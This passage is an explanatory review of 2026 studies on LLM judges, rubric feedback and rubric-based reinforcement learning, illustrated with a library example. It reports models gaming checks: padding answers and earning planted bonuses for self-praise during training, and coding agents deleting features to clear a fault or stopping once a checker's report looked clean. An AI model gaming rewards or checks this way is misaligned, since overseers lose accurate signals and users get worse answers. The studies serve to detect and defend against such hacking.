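Missing documentation hurt both methods, but revision kept its advantage. When the documentation used misleading names, revision did worse than the other method. The model could often guess how to use a tool despite the misleading names, but the rubric included those names as requirements, so the revision loop rewrote correct programs to meet them. A high score then showed only that the program matched the documentation.

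A program check won't necessarily solve this problem. The researchers wrote one that compared each tool call with the documented inputs, and it would also have enforced the wrong names. Even with correct documentation, revising with its reports reached only 0.70 to 0.73 on four OpenAI models, compared with about 0.85 for the LLM judge. The program checked whether the model had called a tool in the proper form, but not whether it was the right tool or the steps came in the right order.

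If the library's rule gives the sale date as 15 March but the sale is on the 14th, a checker that applies the rule perfectly will reject every post with the correct date and send it back for revision until the model gets the date wrong. LeVine and colleagues suggest checking the documentation against the tools themselves before writing the rubric, though they haven't tested this. The library could similarly check the date in its rule against its events calendar.

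## How can one tell whether a correction worked?

When the same checker gives the feedback and grades the revision, its mistakes can look like improvement. For example, if a judge wrongly reports that a library's post has no date, and the model adds a second one, the judge will probably pass the new version. Its records will then show a fault found and fixed, although the post has become slightly worse. If the judge also missed a wrong price in the first version, it will probably miss it again in the revision.

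### A separate grader and a fair comparison

A second model is a better grader than the one that gave the feedback, but the two may still make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel of nine LLM judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one item expected if their errors had been independent. A program or a person is less likely to make the same mistakes as the judge.

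A before-and-after comparison can also overstate the effect of feedback, because some of the gain may come from having a second try. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven models wrote small research projects, graded one another's work and their own, and revised their projects twice. The average score rose from 59 to 76 percent. The writers also revised with the same time and tools but no feedback. Excluding Claude Haiku 4.5, final scores from other graders averaged 74 percent without feedback and 78 percent with it. Models scored their own final projects about 9 points higher than the other graders did.

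A small gain on a single project is weak evidence that a correction worked. When the same grader marked the same project three times, its scores differed by almost 4 points on average. Alexander estimates that about half of the difference between rounds is within the grader's own noise.

### When a judge prefers the answer that is still wrong

An independent judge can also miss a successful correction if it doesn't know what the correction was for. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* by planting errors in good answers from OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult questions, mostly about code, maths and logic. Gemini 3 Flash made four faulty versions of each answer: one swapped cause and effect, one left out a vital detail, one replaced a name or number, and one reversed a logical condition. It also wrote a short user complaint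 about each error, explaining how to fix it.

Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised every faulty answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. The researchers repeated this with 1,000 complaints from real conversations, leaving out those about personal taste.

Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the revisions in two ways. As a fix grader, it received the complaint and graded whether the revision resolved it. As an overall judge, it received only the conversation and the two revisions, and chose the better one or called a tie.

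| Errors and reviser | Resolved without / with the complaint | Judge preferred the revision without / with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% / 96% | 38% / 27% |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 49% / 81% | 34% / 51% |
| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% / 89% | 55% / 33% |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | 26% / 53% | 52% / 35% |

(One passage gives 43 and 78 percent for Qwen's planted errors, but two tables agree on the figures above.)

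In all four rows, revisions made with the complaint resolved it more often than revisions made without it. Yet the overall judge preferred the revisions made without the complaint in every row except Qwen's revisions of planted errors. The researchers also tried GPT-OSS-20B on about 400 planted errors. There, the complaint raised the success rate from 48.5 to 54.7 percent, and the judge slightly preferred the revisions made with it.

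The judge can be right to prefer the revision made without the complaint, because both revisions may have fixed the error and that one may be better written. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked only at pairs in which the revision made with the complaint had resolved it and the other had not. The judge should have chosen the fixed answer every time. With planted errors, it did so for 55 percent of Gemini's pairs and 81 percent of Qwen's. With real complaints, it did so for 34 percent of Gemini's and 54 percent of Qwen's.

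Models may struggle to recognise corrections they couldn't have made themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the fixed answer 88 percent of the time if it had been able to fix that error unaided, and 72 percent if it had needed the complaint. This is consistent with a shared blind spot, but some errors may be hard for any reader to spot.

A failure to detect errors can't fully explain the judge's 93 wrong or tied verdicts on Gemini's 205 pairs either. When the judge compared each original answer with a version that differed only in the planted error, it chose the original 97 to 99 percent of the time. The two revisions in a pair differ in many other ways, which seem to have skewed its verdicts. Style changes made up a larger share of the edits in revisions made without the complaint, and the researchers think the judge rewarded the polish.

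The results for planted errors are much more reliable than those for real complaints. Two human annotators checked samples of the fix grader's verdicts. Their judgments matched the grader's well on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (0.24). A real complaint may also be mistaken or not identify the error, so resolving it doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

The same model graded planted errors well when told what to look for, but poorly when asked which answer was better. To find out whether a model has removed a hashtag, the library should check specifically for the hashtag, though that check won't show what else has changed.

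### Fixed or deleted?

A model can remove a fault by deleting the text that contains it. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) measured how often coding agents do this. Wynter planted 31 faults in 25 proposed changes to open-source software. Each change added a small feature or renamed something, and most of the faults broke a project rule, such as a limit on which parts of the program may depend on others. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each worked on every change five times. A commercial checker, CodeAssure, showed them where a rule was broken and what the repair should achieve.

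The checker normally also warns an agent that has deleted a file belonging to the new feature. With that warning switched off, the results depended heavily on what counted as success.

| Model | Fault gone | Repaired, with the feature's files still there | Repaired, and passed a build and feature check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 71% | 54% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 74% | 70% |
| Fable 5.1 | 100% | 86% | 85% |

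Fable removed the fault in all 125 runs, but in 17 of them it did so by removing the feature. Switching the warning on raised the repair rates in the middle column to 86, 94 and 100 percent. The choice of measure can change which model looks better. Without the checker, Fable removed the fault in more runs than Sonnet (80 against 72 percent) but repaired it in slightly fewer (45 against 47 percent).

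A warning about deleted files misses cases where the agent keeps the file but removes the behaviour that the change was meant to add. This happened in 21 repairs across the whole study. For instance, one rule banned a data-checking function from using code in another part of the program, and some agents responded by deleting the function.

A clean report from the checker isn't enough to show that a correction worked. In one case, a change added a required input to a shared function but left four calls to the function without it. CodeAssure, the checker, reported only one of the four. In four of five runs, Haiku corrected that call and stopped, and CodeAssure then found nothing left to report. Wynter's separate scoring program caught the other three. Without CodeAssure's report, Haiku had fixed the fault completely in all five runs. Sonnet and Fable avoided the problem by giving the new input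 a default value, which fixed all four calls.

Wynter works for the company that makes CodeAssure, and her team wrote both the checker and the scoring program. The agents with the checker also had different instructions and sometimes a second session, which weakens the study's evidence about how much the checker helped. This is less of a problem for the table, because each row applies different measures to the same runs.

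### What the revision broke

A revision can satisfy the request completely and still damage the rest of the text. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, measured both effects in reports by deep research agents, which search the web and write long answers with citations. Experts had written a rubric for each question, and a judge scored each item as absent, partly covered or fully covered. The model that served as the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, then turned an item that the report had not fully covered into a natural-sounding user request, and the agent revised its report. The researchers use two measures:

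incorporation rate = requested items fully covered after revision / items requested

break rate = previously covered items whose score fell / previously covered items

"Previously covered" includes items covered only in part. Suppose the library asks the model to remove the hashtag from its post, and the revision also drops the date. The incorporation rate is 100 percent because the one requested change succeeded. The break rate is 50 percent because the post had met two rules and now breaks one of them. The post still meets two of the three rules, so a simple total would show no change. Kumar and colleagues similarly count the rules fixed and the rules broken after a blind judge's feedback.

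| Agent | Request incorporated | Earlier content broken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 93.6% | 29.7% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 92.6% | 34.3% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0% | 38.6% |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.5% |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% |

The agents did what the user asked more than 90 percent of the time, but four of the five covered less of the whole rubric after revising. If a report covers 12 items and a revision weakens 30 percent of them, making the one change the user asked for weakens three or four items. Even when the user asked only for format changes, which shouldn't affect content, the agents damaged 14 to 28 percent of the earlier content.

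Damage also builds up over several rounds. Sonar handled about 90 percent of requests in its first revision, but after three revisions its report satisfied only 66 percent of all the requests so far. A developer who checks only the latest request would miss this damage.

Turning each request into a detailed edit plan, or giving the revision to a separate model, reduced the damage. For OpenAI's agent, using a separate model cut the break rate on a smaller set of questions from 29.6 to 10.7 percent, and coverage rose by 5.1 points instead of falling by 3.7. But the share of cited claims that their sources supported fell by 30 points, compared with 22 points when the agent revised its own report. The break rate doesn't reflect this drop because it counts only items in the rubric.

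Some apparent breaks are probably judging errors. Two of the researchers reviewed the judge's scores for 30 broken items and agreed with 95.0 percent of the scores before revision and 96.7 percent of those after it. A break is real only if both scores are right, so up to about 8 percent of reported breaks could be false, far too few to explain the results. The agents date from 2025, and newer ones may edit more carefully. In a test on ten questions, OpenAI's stronger o3 version still broke 19 percent of earlier content.

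### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

Sometimes the only affordable grader for thousands of revisions is an imperfect judge. If people have measured its error rates, a developer can still estimate how many revisions are good. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The judge passes the good outputs that escape a false alarm and the bad outputs that it misses, so

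observed pass rate = true rate × (1 − false-alarm rate) + (1 − true rate) × miss rate

Solving for the true rate gives

true pass rate = (observed pass rate − miss rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

The denominator is J, which also determines how much of the training signal remains despite a checker's errors. If J is close to 0, the judge hardly distinguishes good outputs from bad ones, and no formula can recover the true rate from its verdicts.

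Suppose a judge passes 80 percent of the library's revised posts, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and a miss rate of 30 percent. The estimate is

(0.80 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.30) = 0.50 / 0.65 ≈ 0.77

Out of 1,000 posts, about 769 are good. The judge passes 731 of those and 69 of the 231 bad ones, which makes 800.

The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, which doesn't always happen. If the judge had passed 60 percent of the original posts, the true pass rate before revision would have been (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.65, or 46 percent. The revisions would then have raised the true pass rate by 31 points, although the judge's figures would show a rise of 20.

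That calculation assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for the original and revised posts. If the model has learned to write faulty posts that the judge passes, the miss rate on revised posts might be 50 percent. The same 80 percent would then correspond to a true rate of (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.45, or 67 percent, and the real gain would be 21 points.

People therefore need to label outputs like the ones the judge will grade, including revisions. They can't discover a new way of fooling the judge from labels on the original posts, and labels on another model's posts may reflect different faults. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) likewise notes that a judge's error rates can depend on the record it reads, so a developer can't generally apply rates measured on one agent to another. A change only in the share of good posts isn't a problem, because the formula uses separate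 error rates for good and bad posts.

The labels have to come from people or another source that doesn't share the judge's errors. A second LLM that overlooks the same faults would understate the miss rate, so the corrected figure would still be too high.

The number of labels also matters. With labels on 100 good and 100 bad posts, Lee and colleagues' formula would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 71 to 84 percent for the library's true pass rate, even if the judge had graded an unlimited number of posts. With 20 of each, the interval would be about 65 to 100 percent. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each, then adding more of whichever kind narrows the interval faster.

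A developer may only need to know whether faults stay below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the limit instead of the result. If the library accepts faults in at most 10 percent of posts, this judge should flag at most 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10, or 11.5 percent. The library would still need a margin for chance. Neither method identifies which posts are faulty, so a developer can use them to evaluate a repair loop but not to choose which posts to repair.

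### Getting more from a few human labels

With few labels, the estimated error rates can be far off, but the simple formula treats them as exact. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the true rate and both error rates together. They look for the combination that best fits both the outputs with human labels and the much larger number with only the judge's verdict. They also restrict each error rate to a range that is plausible given the human labels. If people labelled 20 posts as bad and the judge missed 6 of them, they would allow only miss rates fairly close to 30 percent. The range narrows as people label more outputs.

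The method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9 percent compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates separately for each group lowered it by up to about 30 percent compared with the best other method. These reductions in squared error mean that the typical error shrank by up to about 5 and 16 percent. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. The real-data tests used fairly small open models on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers, so the gains may differ for other judges and tasks.

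The restriction can introduce a bias if the true error rate lies outside the chosen range. Shen and colleagues analyse the simpler case where a developer fixes the error rates at slightly wrong values, and show that the resulting bias remains no matter how many outputs the judge grades and people label. When most outputs are good, a wrong false-alarm rate does more harm than a wrong miss rate because it applies to more outputs. The method also takes its ranges from the human labels, so it can't correct for people having labelled the wrong kind of output. If the library labelled only original posts, the range could exclude the judge's true miss rate on revised ones.

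## Which makes the better training signal, rules or an overall score?

A wrong verdict in a repair loop spoils one answer, but a model in training receives verdicts on thousands of its answers and learns to write more of whatever scored well. A small fault in a rubric or a judge can therefore change how the model answers every prompt.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Suppose the library trains a chatbot to answer visitors' questions. A visitor asks when and where the book sale opens, and the rubric for that question has three rules:

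- States the opening time (weight 5)
- Names the room (weight 3)
- Gives the prices (weight 2)

As in the hashtag example, a judge marks each rule as met or unmet, and the reward is the combined weight of the rules met divided by the total weight, which is 10 here.

A short answer, "Saturday at 10 a.m., in the main hall", meets the first two rules and scores (5 + 3) / 10, or 0.8. A four-paragraph answer gives the time, the room and the prices, but adds a history of the sale and wrongly says that children's books are free. It meets all three rules and scores 1. The visitor would probably prefer the short answer, but training on this pair would favour the long one.

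The false claim costs nothing because no rule mentions it. The library could add a rule with a negative weight, such as "contains a false statement" at −5. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that gives an answer credit for avoiding such faults:

reward = (weights of desired features present + sizes of weights for faults avoided) / sizes of all weights

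The short answer now scores (8 + 5) / 15, or 0.87, and the long one 10 / 15, or 0.67. But this works only if the judge has the information to identify the claim as false. It can check whether an answer gives a price without any information about the sale.

### Comparing rubrics with a score out of ten

Gunjal and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 questions, either all medical or all science. They kept the training algorithm, the number of answers per question (16) and the judge (GPT-4o-mini) the same. In the baseline, the judge gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 10. In the best rubric version, the judge also saw a list of rules written for that question. They report that the rubric raised results by up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, relative to the baseline's scores.

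GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, using rules written by physicians, so a weakness in this judge could have raised both the reward and the test score. GPQA-Diamond is multiple choice, so software could usually extract the chosen letter, and GPT-4o handled the replies where it couldn't. The smaller gain, on GPQA-Diamond, is therefore less exposed to a judge's mistakes.

Both gains come from the version in which the judge reads the whole rubric but returns a single score. Judging the answer on each rule separately and adding up the results worked less well overall, and using the same four general rules for every question did worse than using rules written for each one. The main result therefore supports writing rules for each question, but not judging each rule separately.

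The rubrics also contained information that the baseline judge lacked, because a stronger model had written them after reading a reference answer. A further test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations helps separate the two effects.

| What the judge had | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
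| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer, without any rules, produced about two thirds of the full gain. But a rubric written without a reference answer did just as well, and in a similar test even rules from a 7-billion-parameter model led to a score of 31.9 percent. Writing down what to look for seems to help even when the writer has no more knowledge than the judge.

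HealthBench may exaggerate this benefit because it also scores answers against rubrics, which favors a model that has learned to cover listed points. The gain from adding the rubric also varied, from 0.1 to 4.7 percentage points across the four judges Gunjal and colleagues used in training.

### A second comparison

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* used a larger judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to pick the better of two answers, and then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the pairs. The researchers also tried Skywork, a reward model trained on preference data to score answers. The first three benchmarks below measure how well a model follows detailed instructions. The last two measure how often an LLM judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4's. All figures are percentages.

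| Training signal | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Overall judge | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Same judge with checklists | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |

Training on checklists improved the model on all five benchmarks, while training on the overall judge's verdicts made it slightly worse on most of them. The checklists' gain on IFEval was measured with the looser check and nearly disappears under the strict one, where the score rose only from 72.5 to 72.6 percent.

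The checklist itself accounts for most of the five-point gap between the two judges on FollowBench. Programs helped score some checklist items, but the model still reached 73.8 percent when the researchers left the programs out.

One example suggests why the judge's overall scores were a poor training signal. Asked to score Spanish translations of a greeting, the judge gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages. With a checklist, the same judge gave them 95 and 0, so training could favour the correct one.

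Training with Skywork's overall scores produced a model that did far better on AlpacaEval, and slightly better on Arena-Hard, than training with checklists. Skywork was also better at picking the preferred answer on RewardBench, for instance by 89.9 to 80.7 percent on difficult chat questions. Yet the model trained with it was worse at following detailed instructions. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to what a model will learn from it.

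### When the training judge is too generous

Both comparisons measured models at the end of training. Mahmoud and colleagues also tracked how the reward and the quality of the answers diverged during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Their reference was a panel of three leading models that were not used in training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The weak judge's rulings matched the panel's majority 83 percent of the time in medicine and 76 percent in science, while the strong judge's matched 92 percent of the time in both.

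Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the rules that the training judge had just begun to mark as met and calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | stayed at 15 to 21% | stayed at 19 to 28% |

Random errors inflate the starting values, because a newly credited rule is one on which the judge has changed its verdict. By comparison, the weak judge had wrongly passed a rule in only about 10 percent of its medical rulings on the original model's answers. The rise is therefore more informative than the starting level, and it also appeared, at about 25 points, in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

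The weak judge's rewards kept rising while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate check graded by GPT-4.1, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its improvement.

The 15 to 21 percent under the strong judge is harder to interpret, because the panel may be no more accurate than that judge. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical experts on about 3,200 rulings, the strong judge scored 80.2 out of 100 on an averaged F1 measure, the panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9, and the weak judge scored 76.3. Some of the rules that the panel judged unmet may therefore have been met.

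The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited rules into three kinds of error. The examples here are invented.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a rule | 36.0% | The rule asks for the date and the time, and the answer gives only the date. |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The rule asks for a statement that the sale is cash only, and the answer says to bring coins. |
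| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The rule asks for the main hall, and the answer says "in the library". |

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type of error was nearly the same. Most errors of the first type involved a rule with two requirements and an answer that met only one. Splitting such rules in two might prevent many of these errors, though nobody tested this here.

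### Planting a weakness on purpose

A real judge has many weaknesses, so it's hard to tell which one a model has exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) introduced one weakness at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B with an ordinary rubric reward plus a bonus of 0.5 for an irrelevant feature, such as certain words, a blessing or praise for the answer itself, and recorded the ordinary reward separately.

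In six of eight set-ups, the model learned to collect a bonus while its ordinary reward stalled or fell. Normal training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The benchmark didn't offer the bonus, so the lower score reflects worse answers by HealthBench's own rules.

The model began to exploit some weaknesses much sooner than others. On medical questions, it took about 68 steps with blessings and 460 with self-praise. It exploited features sooner when they already tended to appear in good answers, perhaps because ordinary training made them more common. Six runs are too few to establish this, but it fits the earlier finding that a model can't be rewarded for a trick it never tries.

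Other LLM-judged benchmarks can fail to show the damage. After training on general instructions, the model rewarded for self-praise scored higher on Arena-Hard than the one trained normally (10.5 against 8.5), although it was much worse at following instructions (23.7 against 33.3 percent on IFBench). Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewarded some of the same habits.

### Better by the rules, worse overall

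A judge that applies every rule correctly can still reward a padded answer. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues asked a panel to compare the original model with one trained on medical rubrics under a strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when it didn't.

The same three models gave both sets of verdicts, so the reversal comes from the different standard, not from a weak judge. Without the rubrics, they rated answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities, and the trained model had improved on only one.

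| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The rubrics explain much of this pattern. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 rules and found that rules rewarding an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2 percent of the weight. Rules rewarding it for being correct or for leaving something out carried 8.6 percent. The trained model met 42.5 percent of the inclusion rules, up from 27.6 percent before training, but slightly fewer of the others. Its answers were also 2.8 times as long and contained more false claims. The researchers didn't retrain the model with different weights, so they can't rule out other causes.

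Rules against faults are hard to write, though adding more of them is an obvious response. In one of Gunjal and colleagues' tests, removing all the "pitfall" rules left the HealthBench score at 37.2 percent. The wording may be one reason. The model writing the rubrics had instructions to begin each pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and a "Does not mention" rule is in effect another requirement to include content.

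The panel can be wrong when it judges without a rubric, too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with human experts only on individual rules, not on overall quality, so nobody knows whether doctors or patients would also prefer the original answers. The LLMs on a panel can make the same mistakes about which medical claims are false.

Even the "rubric-free" judges had a written standard. Their prompt listed the qualities to rate and told them to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That instruction is sensible, but it favours the kind of answer the original model wrote. The experiment is good evidence that the rubrics left out qualities a reasonable standard would include. It is weaker evidence of how much worse the trained model had become, since judges given a different prompt might have given more credit for completeness.

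### Making a rubric harder to exploit

A stronger training judge helps most with rules that are already in the rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, switching from the weak judge to the strong one reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in science, the panel without a rubric preferred the trained model on only 37.6 percent of questions. Price also limits the use of a strong judge, because the judge must rule on every answer at every training step.

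A cheaper method is to vary the rules used in the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random 30 or 50 percent of each rubric's rules at each training step. It scored all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining rules, so that no answer could win just by being scored on easier ones. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much, checked the results on separate questions. The table gives Claude's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model.

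| Rules removed at each step | Medicine, best | Medicine, late average | Science, best | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout, which scores answers on a random half of the rules, improved the averages over steps 400 to 600 by up to 7 points. It reduced the late decline but didn't prevent it. On the science questions, the score still fell by 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropout also can't make up for a missing rule, so if no rule penalises false claims, they still go unpenalised.

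Near-duplicate rules make random removal less effective. Suppose three rules all ask for clear organisation and each has an independent 50 percent chance of removal. All three are removed together only 12.5 percent of the time (0.5³), so a model that opens every answer with a tidy list is still rewarded for it in the other 87.5 percent of cases. Removing similar rules as a group raises the chance that all three are removed to 50 percent, and the researchers report that this further improved Claude's scores.

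Stopping training in time would have helped more than dropout. Without dropout, the science model peaked at 67.5 percent, ten points above the best late-training average with dropout. The peak is hard to notice because the training judge's rewards keep rising.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, and then measured how probable the same model found those answers without the rubric:

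gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative and moves towards 0 as the model learns to write such answers unprompted. In all four main runs, the gap and the panel's reward reached their best values within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak judge, the gap then stopped narrowing or widened again, while the training reward kept rising.

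A developer can also repair a rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model write bad answers that met every rule. One answer named Paris as the capital of France but put it in Asia, an error the rubric didn't check for. If a second judge confirmed the fault, another model revised the rubric. The software kept the revision only if the bad answer lost marks under it and a reviewer approved the new rules. The process ran for up to seven rounds.

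The repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1 percent of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 70.1 percent for rubrics written in one go and 74.0 percent for the best rival method. Without a deliberate search for exploits, the method reached only 72.8 percent. When the researchers used rubrics to train three models, the repaired ones gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons.

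This seems to conflict with the security rubrics that became far too strict when a model revised them without human labels. One reason for the difference may be that the rulings are combined differently. The security reports had to meet every rule, so one unreasonable rule failed them all. Here, the reward is the share of rules met, so a rule that every answer breaks lowers all their rewards equally, which makes no difference to GRPO.

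### Does a correct decision teach the correct reason?

A model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rewarding a model for its decisions also teaches it to explain them. The test used access policies, which are lists of rules for allowing or blocking an AI agent's actions. Each case has ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so a program can work out exactly which features decide each one.

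The model had to state the decision and cite the features behind it. These are facts about the case, so citing one is more like pointing to "#BookSale" than naming the hashtag rule. The exact score combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of deciding features that the model cites:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In one case, a model cited eight features, including all three that decided the matter. Its recall was 1 and its precision was 3/8, which gives an F1 of 0.55.

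The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with different rewards and scored its explanations on 96 cases from policies it hadn't seen. Where two figures are given, they come from two runs.

| What the reward checked | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 |
| The decision only | 0.71 |
| Whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision | 0.67, 0.64 |
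| Whether the deciding features were all cited | 0.69 |
| Precision and recall, with an LLM reading the citations | 0.87 |
| Precision and recall, exactly | 0.84, 0.91 |

Rewarding the decision alone didn't improve the explanations. The model already made the right decisions, so its answers to a given question nearly always received the same reward, and it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. On harder cases, it might pick up some correct reasoning while learning to decide, but this experiment can't show that.

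The next two rewards did more harm because neither penalised extra citations. All ten features together always determine the decision, and the model moved towards listing them all. In one run, it went from citing about five features to more than eight. In the other, its explanations scored 0.94 on the test cases under the flawed check, but their exact score was 0.67.

Using an LLM caused no measurable harm, but the LLM only identified which features an explanation cited, and a program with access to the right answer did everything else. This result also comes from a single run.

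In ten further runs with other software and two models, the reward for sufficient citations always led to worse explanations than the exact reward. The difference was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.2 in the original runs, and in three of the ten it was small enough to be noise. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several possible causes of the smaller difference, but their tests supported none.

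They also propose a test that a developer can run before training. Given pairs of explanations whose quality is already known, it counts how often a checker scores the worse explanation higher, with a tie counting as half. The decision-only check failed 50 percent of the time, the same as chance, and the check for sufficient citations failed 21 percent of the time. On a similar test, the LLM reader failed 9 percent of the time. The library could test its rubric in the same way with short and padded answers.

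### What a single number leaves out

Under the library's rubric, an answer can earn a reward of 0.5 by giving only the opening time, which is worth 5 points out of 10, or by giving the room and the prices but not the time, which is worth 3 + 2. Both answers get the same reward in training, though the first needs the room and prices added and the second needs the time. The sentence "The answer doesn't say when the sale opens" identifies which correction is needed.

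Written feedback can be used to train a model in more than one way. *Constitutional AI* trains a model on answers it has rewritten after criticism. Another method compares the probability the model gives each word with and without the feedback in its prompt. If the feedback is that the time is missing, for example, the model should give "at 10 a.m." a much higher probability when the prompt includes that feedback. Training can then raise the probability of those particular words when the feedback is absent. GRPO, by contrast, applies one number to every word of an answer, including the parts that were already right.

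Mahmoud and colleagues' warning sign measures the same kind of difference, although they used it only to monitor training. Their results suggest how much a rubric's text can convey that its score doesn't. With the rules in its prompt, the untrained model earned a reward of 0.75 from the panel in medicine and 0.65 in science. Without the rules, the models trained under the weak judge earned far less throughout training. Their rewards stayed at least 0.45 (medicine) and 0.32 (science) below what the same models earned with the rules. The models could already write answers that met most of the rules when they could read them, but hundreds of training steps with scores alone had not taught them to do so without the rules.

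This doesn't establish that training on the text would close the gap. A rule can give away the answer. For example, one of Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics requires a response to recommend "about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first 4 hours". A model given this rule can copy the dose without being able to calculate it for the next patient. The panel's rewards were also based only on the rules in the rubric, so a model trained on the text of those rules could become just as long-winded as one trained on the score.
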